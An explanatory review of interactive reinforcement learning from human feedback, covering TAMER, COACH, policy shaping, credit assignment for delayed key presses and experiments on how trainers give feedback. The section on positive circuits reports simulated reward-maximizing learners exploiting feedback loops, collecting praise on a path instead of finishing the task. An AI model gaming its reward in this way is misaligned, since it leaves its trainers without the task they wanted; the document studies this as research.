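# Human trainer feedback as a judgement of future value in interactive reinforcement learning

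## What is a trainer's feedback, and how does it differ from a reward?

In interactive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a person teaches an agent by watching it act and signalling "good" or "bad". The agent may be a robot, a player in a video game or a figure on a simulated grid, and it adjusts its behaviour while the person is still watching. The method descends from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the idea of *shaping*, or reinforcing closer and closer approximations of the behaviour a trainer wants. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) applied the term to machines, and teaching a task through live feedback is now called *interactive shaping*.

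Knox and Stone describe an agent that repeatedly receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. A person who understands the task watches and occasionally sends a positive or negative number that reflects a judgement of the last few actions. The agent has to learn the best way to behave from those numbers. The equipment can be as simple as the two keys that Knox and Stone (2014) gave trainers in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, one worth +1 and the other −1. They told the trainers that faster pressing meant stronger feedback and that the agent could cope with small delays, but did not tell them the keys' numerical values.

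In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives the agent a number at every step. In the interactive setting, nobody programs this function. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as being "in the human teacher's mind". Trainers are often used because, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself for many real problems. The trainer doesn't need to be able to perform the task. For example, many more people can tell whether a simulated helicopter is flying well than can fly one.

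The trainer has a task in mind, which Knox and Stone call the task objective, and the designer gives the agent a quantity to maximize, which they call the learning objective. An agent can maximize its learning objective perfectly and still fail at the task. Which quantity the designer should choose depends on what the trainer's key presses mean. Researchers have called this signal reinforcement, human reward and evaluative feedback. *Trainer feedback* is the safer name because researchers disagree about whether the signal is a reward.

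### Reward, return, value and advantage

The vocabulary for the dispute comes from standard reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook, divide the agent's life into steps. At each step the agent observes a *state* $s$ and picks an *action* $a$. One step later it receives a number, the *reward* $R$, and finds itself in a new state. Its *policy* $\pi$ is the rule it acts by: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

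$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 is safe in an *episodic* task, which ends at a goal or a failure, but in a *continuing* task, which never ends, the undiscounted sum of rewards could be infinite.

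The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Averaging the action values over the policy's own choices gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it is than what the agent would do on average in that state. A star marks the best possible policy, so $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards, and $A^*$ is the advantage measured against perfect behaviour. $A^*$ is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

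Values are harder to obtain than rewards. In the *Introduction* to the same textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. The environment gives the agent rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from everything it experiences. They consider an efficient method for estimating values the most important component of almost every reinforcement learning algorithm. A trainer who could supply values directly would therefore spare the agent this estimation, which is the hardest part of its work.

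### A dog at a junction

This example is adapted from a virtual dog-training task in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). A dog stands at a junction with its food on the far side of a flower bed. Walking straight through the flowers takes two steps and ends with a reward of only 1, because the owner minds about the flowers. The short way round takes four steps and ends with a reward of 4, and the long way round takes six steps and ends with a reward of 3. All the reward comes on the last step, so the reward for the first step is 0 on every route. The dog never changes route once it has set off. Since the walk always ends, $\gamma$ can be 1, which makes each route's return equal to its final reward.

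Immediate reward gives the dog no guidance. All three first steps have a reward of 0, so an agent that maximized the next reward could only choose at random. A little foresight is worse than none here, because the dog tramples the flowers for any positive discount factor below one half. With $\gamma = 0.4$, for example, the flower bed is worth $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ at the junction, while the short way is worth $0.4^3 \times 4$, or about 0.26. At $\gamma = 1$, the short way has the highest action value, with $Q = 4$, compared with 3 for the long way and 1 for the flower bed.

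The dog's habits don't affect those action values, because it has no choices left after the first step, but they do affect the advantages. If the dog always takes the same route, the value of the junction is the return of that route, and subtracting it from each action value gives the following advantages.

| The dog's habit | Value of the junction | Advantage of the flower bed | Advantage of the long way | Advantage of the short way |
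|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Long way | 3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Short way | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The long way is worth 3 in every row, but its advantage is +2 for a dog that habitually takes the flower bed, 0 for one that already goes the long way, and −1 for one that knows the short way. Mixed habits give advantages in between. If a dog splits its walks evenly between the flower bed and the short way, the junction is worth 2.5, so the long way has an advantage of +0.5. The bottom row is $A^*$ because the short way is the best policy.

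Within a row, the advantages rank the routes exactly as $Q$ does, so a learner that received a complete row at once could choose correctly using either quantity. During training, however, the dog's habits change while the learner still holds earlier signals. A +2 for the long way from the first minute therefore can't be compared directly with a 0 for the short way from the tenth.

### Four readings of a key press

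Suppose the dog takes its first step along the long way and the trainer presses "good". Researchers have built learning algorithms on four accounts of what that press means.

The most literal account is that the press is a reward. The agent receives +1, adds it to the other presses it expects, and maximizes the sum. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this has worked in some settings, such as the control of a prosthetic arm and a software agent in an online chat room. But the trainer must make sure that the feedback contains no accidental exploits. A trainer who presses "good" at every step that avoids the flowers gives six presses on the long way and only four on the short way, so a far-sighted agent that sums them will prefer the long way. Sutton and Barto warn designers about a similar problem. They argue that a reward should tell the agent what to achieve, "not how you want it achieved",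 whereas a person who comments on each step of a walk is mostly commenting on how it is done. In their example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Another account treats the trainer's feedback as a label of the action's full value, including its later consequences. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a robotics paper, states that evaluative feedback, unlike a standard reward, reflects the long-term consequences of each action because the teacher already knows the domain. The learner can therefore predict the label for each available action and take the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future feedback. Knox and Stone's TAMER algorithm works this way. The labels need not equal the optimal action values, $Q^*$, because any labels that rank the actions correctly lead to the same choices.

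Adding up labels of this kind would be a mistake. In the dog example, if the trainer signals the true action value at every step, the signals total 16 on the short way (4 at each of four steps) and 18 on the long way (3 at each of six steps). An agent that sums them counts the same future reward repeatedly and picks the long way. It would correctly pick the short way if it only compared the signals at the junction, which are 4 for the short way and 3 for the long way.

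Surveys describe TAMER in ways that seem to conflict. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, say that it takes feedback as a reward function, while *Correct Me if I am Wrong* equates its model with $Q^*$. The difference is mostly in wording. At $\gamma = 0$ the return is just the next signal, so a model of the signal is also an action-value function, as Knox and Stone observe. Whether the feedback reflects any foresight about the task depends on the trainer, and this equivalence does not establish it.

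MacGlashan and colleagues propose a third account, in which the trainer compares the learner's action with what it currently tends to do. "Good" for taking the long way then means "better than your usual", and a dog that already knew the short way would get "bad" for the same step. In reinforcement learning this comparison is called an advantage, and the COACH algorithm treats feedback as one. Positive feedback fades as the dog improves, because no action can be better than perfect habits. Trainers cannot see the dog's policy, so they have to infer it from the dog's behaviour.

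On the remaining account a press carries no quantity at all and serves as evidence of the policy the trainer wants. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each signal as a "right" or "wrong" label on whether the action was optimal, and allow for mistakes. If a label is correct with probability $C$, and an action has collected $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

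$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give $\Delta = 2$ and a probability of about 0.94 that the action is right. The scheme doesn't record how good an action is. The long way and the flower bed both count as wrong, although the long way falls short of the best route by 1 and the flower bed by 3. Silence can also be evidence about an action. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin and colleagues, 2014) found that trainers follow different strategies and that some withhold feedback to show that an action was correct, or that it was incorrect.

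So one "good" on the long way could mean one more point towards a total, a high value, an improvement on the flower bed, or "this is the route I want". The dog should act differently in each case. If the trainer means only that the long way is an improvement, but the dog understands that it is the route the trainer wants, the dog may settle on it and never try the short one.

The strongest evidence is against the idea that teachers expect a learner to add up rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect this or expect the learner to treat feedback as a comment on the action. Both of their experiments favoured the second account, whether people judged isolated actions or taught a learner over time. The result does not distinguish among the other three accounts, since value labels,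 comparisons and statements of the wanted policy are all comments on an action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the standard sense as this literature's central theoretical contribution. Some engineers still use feedback as a reward, however. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites recent work in which giving the learner live scalar feedback directly as a reward at every step led to superior performance on difficult visual tasks. There may also be no single answer for all trainers, as Zhang and colleagues point out that the nature of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives.

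### Two delays

"Delayed feedback" can refer to two different things, one of which is the lag from the trainer's reaction time. The trainer has to see what the agent did, judge it and press a key, which MacGlashan and colleagues estimate takes about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In the grid world that Knox and Stone used in 2014, each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, so a key press was seldom far from the action it judged. One task in the 2009 experiments was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car acted roughly every 0.15 seconds, so a press could refer to any of the last four or five actions. The learner then has to divide the credit among them, which is awkward but manageable because the action being judged falls within a window of known length.

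The other delay, between an action and its consequences, has no such limit. The reward for the dog's choice at the junction comes up to six steps later, and the reward for a chess player's opening may not come until the end of the game. When a late reward arrives, a standard reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its past actions led to it. Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that an attentive trainer removes this problem. The trainer considers an action's long-term effects and judges it within moments of seeing it, so the only delay left is the trainer's short reaction time. Teaching the agent then becomes supervised learning, in which the agent learns from examples to predict labels.

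If the trainer's feedback already accounts for an action's future effects, the learner can take whichever action it expects the trainer to like best, without planning or estimating long-run value. On this account, all the foresight comes from the trainer. A trainer who reacted only to what had already happened would give no feedback at the junction and would start scolding once the dog was among the flowers. Knox and Stone left one class of task for later work, in which the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results arrive too late for the trainer to judge it in time.

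## How does TAMER learn from a trainer's judgement without looking ahead?

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", leaves all the foresight to the trainer, so the agent only has to learn how the trainer would judge each action. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tried the method on the video game Tetris. A year later, they extended it to tasks in which actions come too fast for a trainer to judge them one at a time. Once trained, the agent can keep acting after the trainer has left.

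### Predicting the next key press

Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer's feedback follows some function $H(s,a)$, which gives the signal the trainer would send for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent cannot see $H$, so it learns an estimate, $\hat H(s,a)$, by repeating four steps for as long as it acts:

1. It adds up the feedback $h$ that has arrived since its last step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with the model's prediction for the action being judged and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
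3. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for every action available there.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

The designer can choose any model that learns from examples. Knox and Stone used a linear one, in which a list of numbers, the features $f(s,a)$, describes the action and its situation. Each feature has a weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum:

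$$\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$$

After each signal, the agent changes the weights in proportion to the error and to the features:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far one signal can move the weights.

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces of different shapes into full rows, which then disappear. The agent's action is to choose where a piece lands. The features measure how the landing changes the board, including the number of covered holes and the height of the tallest column. Suppose that all the weights start at zero, that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that the agent places a piece which creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one. The trainer presses "bad", so $h$ is −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for height becomes −0.1. This single key press changes the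 agent's choice on the next board, which the trainer has never judged. A placement that creates one hole now scores −0.2 and a placement that only adds one to the height scores −0.1, so the agent prefers the extra height.

The Tetris agent looks ahead by only one placement. To compute the features, it works out what the board would look like after each possible placement, before the next piece appears. It does not estimate the feedback on later placements.

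The agent skips the update when the trainer is silent because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped because they are satisfied with the result. This rule preserves what the agent has learned after training ends, but it discards information when a trainer uses silence as a signal, as Loftin and colleagues found some do.

Because the steps are small and the lessons short, $\hat H$ may never reach the true size of $H$, but this does no harm because only the ranking of actions within each state matters. This is also why the model has to rate actions. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that a model of feedback based on the state alone produced no appreciable learning. With such a model, the trainer has to get all the states ranked correctly against each other, whereas a model of actions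 only has to rate the best action in each state highest.

### Why the discount factor can be zero

Two premises about trainers justify this design, and *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, states both. The first is that a trainer's feedback is a full judgement of an action, including its long-term effects. The paper gives the example of a trainer who punishes a checkers move that loses no pieces, knowing that it will lead to trouble later. The second is that feedback lags behind the action only by the trainer's reaction time.

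Together, the premises mean that the agent gets a correct label for each action almost as soon as it acts, so it can use supervised learning. The dog at the junction can learn from a press just after its first step, without having to finish the walk and trace the final reward back to that choice.

The link to standard methods is close enough that Knox and Stone published a recipe for converting Sarsa(λ), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. Sarsa corrects its action values using the error

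$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The middle term is the agent's own estimate of everything still to come. Including it lets news of a distant reward travel back to earlier actions, but it also means that the agent corrects one guess by means of another. The recipe sets $\gamma$ to 0, which deletes the middle term, and puts the trainer's signal $h$ in place of the reward $r$. The error that remains is $h - Q(s,a)$, which is TAMER's prediction error with $Q$ written for $\hat H$. The other changes are to choose the highest-rated action every time, skip the update when $h$ is 0, switch off Sarsa's mechanism for passing credit to earlier actions, and consider lowering the step size to 0.01 or less.

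The arithmetic works whatever the trainer has in mind, so it doesn't add foresight to the feedback. If the trainer scolds the dog only once it is among the flowers, the model will learn low ratings for steps through the flowers. But with $\gamma$ at 0, it can't pass those ratings back to the junction, where the dog made the mistake, so the dog would keep walking into the flower bed. An agent with a higher discount factor could learn to avoid the flowers from the same scolding.

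Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, liken the trainer's signal to a noisy, slightly delayed sample of the return that the trainer expects from the action. They add that this expectation depends on the trainer's understanding of the task and predictions of the agent's later behaviour, either of which may be wrong. In 2009, Knox and colleagues said that nobody had tested experimentally the premise that trainers consider an action's future effects, although they thought TAMER's results on Tetris seemed to support it. That support is fairly weak, because a trainer can see a covered hole as soon as the piece lands and punish it without thinking about the rest of the game.

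### Dividing a key press among fast actions

The assumption that feedback is prompt is enough by itself when actions are slow. The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so it could apply each signal to the placement just completed. In Knox and Stone's first version, however, the feedback on a placement reached the model two turns later, so the agent could repeat a bad move once before the punishment took effect. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) puts the limit for this simple approach at roughly one action per second.

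For faster tasks the agent has to work out which action a key press refers to. Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at a single action and describe the trainer's reaction time with a probability density $f_{\text{delay}}$. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

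$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f_{\text{delay}}(x)\,dx$$

The shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, the task with the car in the valley, Knox and Stone used a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so they treated all delays in that range as equally likely and all others as impossible. The density has a height of 2.5 because its area must be 1. Each action lasted about 0.15 seconds. If a press arrives exactly as an action ends, TAMER divides the credit as follows.

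| When the action took place (seconds before the press) | Overlap with the window (seconds) | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit because the trainer has not had time to react to it. In 2008 Knox and Stone had suggested a different scheme for fast tasks, in which the latest action before the press would get the most credit and earlier actions steadily less.

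The agent then multiplies each action's features by its share, adds the results together and uses the sum to make one update. Suppose the car pushed left during the two oldest actions in the table and right during the next one, and the trainer presses "bad". If the model had one weight for each direction, both starting at zero, and a step size of 0.1, the weight for left would fall by 0.075 and the weight for right by 0.025. The push to the right receives a quarter of the penalty, even though the trainer may not have objected to it. The method relies on further presses to correct such errors.

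Real reaction times don't follow a flat density. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, which climbs quickly to a peak and then tails off, because it resembled the psychologist William Hockley's measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. They also suggested fitting the curve to each trainer by having the trainer do a similar search task. The Mountain Car agent still used a flat density, as did a later robot called Nexi, with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

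In the work with Nexi, the trainer sometimes judged something other than what the robot had recorded, a problem that no choice of density would solve. The robot learned to approach, avoid or keep its distance from an object that the trainer moved around, and Knox and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch caused nearly all the failed sessions. The robot's body moved later than its commands, so the team made each action last at least 1.5 seconds to let the trainer see it. When the object left the cameras' range, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer judged the robot by the real one. After the team added an alarm for this, the robot learned the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. The paper's first author was the only trainer.

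Trainers may also react to an action that has not happened yet. Knox and colleagues describe an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. The owner wants to stop the dog from eating it, but TAMER would assign the shout to the staring. The researchers expected agents to learn better if they could also use feedback on intended actions, but knew of no obvious way to divide credit between the past and the future. In the Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone handled the problem by instructing trainers not to give feedback on actions they merely anticipated.

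### Exploring through punishment

Designers usually make reinforcement learning agents act at random now and then so that they don't get stuck on their first success. A TAMER agent can instead always take the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone found that this worked on Tetris and Mountain Car because a good trainer punishes an unwanted action until its prediction drops below that of some other action, which the agent then tries.

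In the junction example, two punishments can lead the dog to try all three routes without any random choices. Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.6 for the flower bed, 0.2 for the long way and 0.1 for the short way, and each signal moves a prediction halfway towards the trainer's label. The dog heads for the flowers and the trainer presses "bad". The prediction for the flower bed falls to −0.2, so on the next walk the dog takes the long way. The trainer wants the short way and presses "bad" again, which lowers the prediction for the long way to −0.4. The dog then tries the short way, the trainer presses "good", and the prediction for that route rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

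Now suppose the trainer has never noticed the short way. When the dog first takes the long way, the trainer praises it, and the prediction for that route rises to 0.6. The dog will then never try the short way. Knox and Stone say that the agent needs some other method of choosing actions when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or cannot value them.

Knox and Stone set up their experiments so that trainers were unlikely to be in that position. They told the AI students and postdocs who trained Mountain Car agents to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a nearly optimal strategy. They suggested that Tetris trainers punish more and praise less until the desired move appeared, and then reward it heavily. So the finding that greedy choice explores enough comes from trainers who knew what good behaviour looked like and had been told how to get it from the agent.

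Punishment can also make an agent drop a good action by mistake, because once the agent stops taking the action, it gets no new feedback on it. For Nexi, Knox and colleagues pulled the predictions towards zero so that a few harsh signals early in a lesson would not make the robot stop taking an action altogether. The pull was stronger the less the robot's current situation resembled the one in which the trainer had given the feedback.

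Making agents choose bad actions on purpose did not help them learn in the one experiment that tried it. Knox and colleagues had 79 people train Tetris agents. Greedy agents always took the action with the highest prediction. A second group chose worse placements more often when their trainer's feedback became less frequent, and a third did so on a schedule copied from another trainer's session. The researchers expected the second group to learn best, because bad placements would attract more feedback, but the greedy agents learned significantly better than both other groups. Knox and colleagues suspected that bad placements made less useful examples or lowered the quality of the feedback. The agents that chose bad placements sometimes took the worst one available, so the experiment doesn't show whether milder exploration would do any harm.

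### Changing standards and hidden results

TAMER's designers expected $H$ to change during training. Knox and colleagues describe teaching a dog to touch a coloured circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, but once it does so reliably, gives fewer and smaller rewards for approaching and saves the large ones for touching the circle. They conjectured that people would train software the same way, rewarding improvement more than absolute quality. Knox and Stone expected this too, but said they had not studied it experimentally. Their nearest evidence came from Cobot, the chat-room agent, which received less and less feedback even though it was learning its users' preferences. Either rising standards or boredom could explain that decline.

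The remedy was a model in which older signals gradually lose influence. With a fixed step size, each new signal on an action reduces the influence of the older ones by the same fraction. In the simple case where every action has its own prediction and $\alpha$ is 0.01, an old signal loses half its influence after about 69 more signals on that action. This works only if the trainer keeps pressing keys. An owner who raises the standard by giving weaker praise will lower the prediction, but one who stops praising will not change it, because the agent ignores silence. The dog would go on approaching the wall until the owner punished it for stopping there.

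If trainers do reward improvement, their signals also fall short of the full judgement that the foresight premise requires, since a trainer would praise a beginner for an action but give an expert nothing for the same one. Knox and Stone made a broader concession in 2010, calling human feedback "fundamentally flawed" because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They compared it with a programmed reward, which defines the task perfectly but carries little information at each step, whereas a trainer's signal carries a great deal and is sometimes wrong. The TAMER agent has no other source of information, so Knox and Stone, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, expect the trainer's feedback to limit its performance.

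The design also makes more work for the trainer. According to *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013), a trainer has to "micromanage" a short-sighted agent. The trainer must convey the right action in every kind of situation, such as turning left at a particular corner, because the agent cannot work backwards from a signal that it has reached the goal. The amount of work depends on how well the model generalizes from situations the trainer has judged to those the trainer has not.

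TAMER relies on the trainer being able to fully judge an action when it happens and giving that judgement almost immediately. Neither condition holds in tasks with hidden behaviour or late results, which Knox and Stone set aside in 2009. A trainer who cannot tell where an action is leading cannot fully judge it at the time. If the trainer waits for the result and then presses "bad", TAMER will attribute the feedback to whatever the agent was doing a fraction of a second before the press.

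## Do trainers judge actions by what they expect to follow?

TAMER can do without planning only if trainers weigh an action's likely results before they press a key. Knox and Stone assumed this in 2009 but had no measurements of it. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal write that people can model the delayed outcome of a behaviour and give feedback on it immediately. Few would dispute that people have this ability, but it is less obvious that they use it while watching an agent act, with perhaps half a second to respond.

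The agents' success is indirect evidence that trainers judge actions by what they expect to follow. TAMER's Tetris agents cleared an average of 50 lines per game after fewer than five games of training. According to Knox and colleagues, algorithms without a human trainer needed tens or hundreds of games to reach that level. An agent with a discount factor of 0 could not have learned so well from feedback that ranked the placements badly. But trainers can punish covered holes as soon as they see them, so they could rank most placements well without thinking about the rest of the game. The designers also helped by describing the board to the agent using features that matter later in the game.

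An agent's success in learning from feedback shows that the feedback was useful, but not how trainers decided what feedback to give. Researchers have to study the trainers to find that out.

### Rewards for the next move

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. The robot learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the sum of future rewards, and used a discount factor of 0.75.

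Trainers used the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 whenever they liked. They could also click on an object to tell the robot that the reward was about that object. The instructions described both as feedback and said that trainers could not tell the robot what to do. The algorithm ignored which object a trainer had clicked, so the clicks only recorded what the trainer meant.

A trainer judging what the robot has just done should click on the object it last used. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards went to that object. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at moments when the robot was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray on it was empty. They argued that a reward for the empty bowl could only mean "use this next", because the robot had not yet done anything useful with it. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave rewards of this kind. In interviews, many said they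 had used object rewards to point to the next object, and some added that it didn't seem to work.

In a companion paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then modified the robot to use guidance. In a second user study, its learning improved significantly on several measures.

Encouraging a future action is different from judging a past action by its expected results. One trainer might press "good" to urge the dog on when it turns its head towards the short way at the junction. Another might press "good" after the dog has taken its first step along the short way, because that step leads to the food. Both trainers are thinking about the future, but TAMER's premise requires the second kind of feedback.

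A trainer can encourage an action without predicting what will follow. A cook who knows the recipe can point to the bowl without considering what would happen if the robot picked up the tray instead. The kitchen results therefore show that trainers often have the next step in mind, but they don't show that trainers weigh consequences.

They may also overstate how often trainers steer when given only two keys. Clicking on an object is a natural way to point, and the trainers had no other way to give directions. In an experiment that removed any possibility of steering, Knox and Stone (2012) compared people who believed they were teaching an agent with people who believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar feedback. Nobody can steer a recording, so this suggests that much of trainers' feedback is judgement of what they have seen.

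A single press can also be both feedback on the past action and guidance about what the robot should do next. *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, a later paper from the kitchen-robot project, treats negative feedback this way, so "no" can mean both "that was wrong" and "now do something else".

### A comment or an incentive?

A trainer who judges an action may still expect the learner to treat the judgement as a reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using a virtual dog that had to reach a house by following a path around a garden. The world was a grid of nine tiles, and the correct route was four steps long.

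The test relies on *positive circuits*, loops of behaviour whose feedback adds up to more than zero. Suppose the owner praises each correct step, scolds the dog for entering the garden and praises it for coming out again. A dog that treats the feedback as comments on its actions will learn the route, but one that seeks the largest total reward may earn more by walking part of the route, cutting back through the garden and starting again, without entering the house. Teachers who expected the dog to add up rewards would avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the dog exploited them.

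In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps covering every possible move. They used a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). Their feedback for one six-step loop through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop with a positive total. Thirty-five of them thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they did expect dogs to accept some punishment for greater reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, which first reported the experiment, found only one person whose feedback fitted a learner that maximizes total reward.

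The words on the slider made little difference. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, labelling the slider with only physical rewards and punishments for half of them and only praise and scolding for the other half. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

People also gave net positive feedback for walking in a loop when they taught one dog over several days. The dog was scripted to improve gradually. After two perfect days it walked the six-step loop, and the total feedback from 37 people averaged +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop, and the average total fell to +0.19. This was not distinguishable from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps along the way.

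In the most demanding test, which Ho and colleagues ran three times with 180 people each, the learners responded to the feedback. Two runs used virtual dogs and one used a virtual child. Some learners maximized total reward, and others treated each signal as evidence of the correct action. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably went on to complete the task. The others kept collecting praise on the path. The better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the less successful people were at training it, and people did not cut the rewards it was exploiting.

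Reward maximizers could learn the task, since a simulated teacher taught all of them by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The human teachers failed because they kept giving feedback on each step. People seem to think of punishment as feedback too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that carries a message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

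These experiments are strong evidence that teachers don't use feedback as an incentive. They are much weaker evidence on whether teachers think ahead, because the instructions specified which route to teach. Participants could check each step against the instructions without thinking about where it led.

Some of the feedback is evidence against the idea that trainers judge actions by what they expect to follow. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of responses in the first experiment, 15 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged the kind of tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised the dog for walking along the path away from the house. Someone judging that step by its results should rate it poorly, because it takes the dog further from its goal, the house. Only five of the 16 had left the house out when they described the task beforehand,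 so misunderstanding cannot explain the pattern. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the full route.

One result suggests that trainers do consider what will follow an action. In the first of the experiments with a single dog, people gave larger rewards for correct steps closer to the house. Feedback based on discounted value would also rise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the door, the four correct steps are worth about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A trainer who only marks steps right or wrong has no reason to reward the later ones more. But the increase was only about 0.06 per step, and in the longer version it was smaller and not statistically significant.

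### Regret and summed reward

A better test of foresight would be to tell people what the outcomes are worth and let them work out how to behave. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this, although their participants compared pairs of short clips instead of pressing keys during a lesson. Engineers often infer a reward function from such comparisons, which requires a model of how people choose.

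The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward in it. If $\Sigma r(\sigma)$ is the sum of the rewards during clip $\sigma$, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Sigma r(\sigma_1) - \Sigma r(\sigma_2)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a larger difference makes the choice more certain.

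Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. In a task without chance events, and with no discounting,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\Sigma r(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here $V^*(\text{start})$ is the best return available when the clip begins, and $V^*(\text{end})$ is the best return still available when it stops. The probability of preferring clip 1 is $\text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$.

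The term $V^*(\text{end})$ covers rewards that come after the last frame, which a viewer has to anticipate. Summed reward leaves them out. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but it has much more regret because a crash is about to follow.

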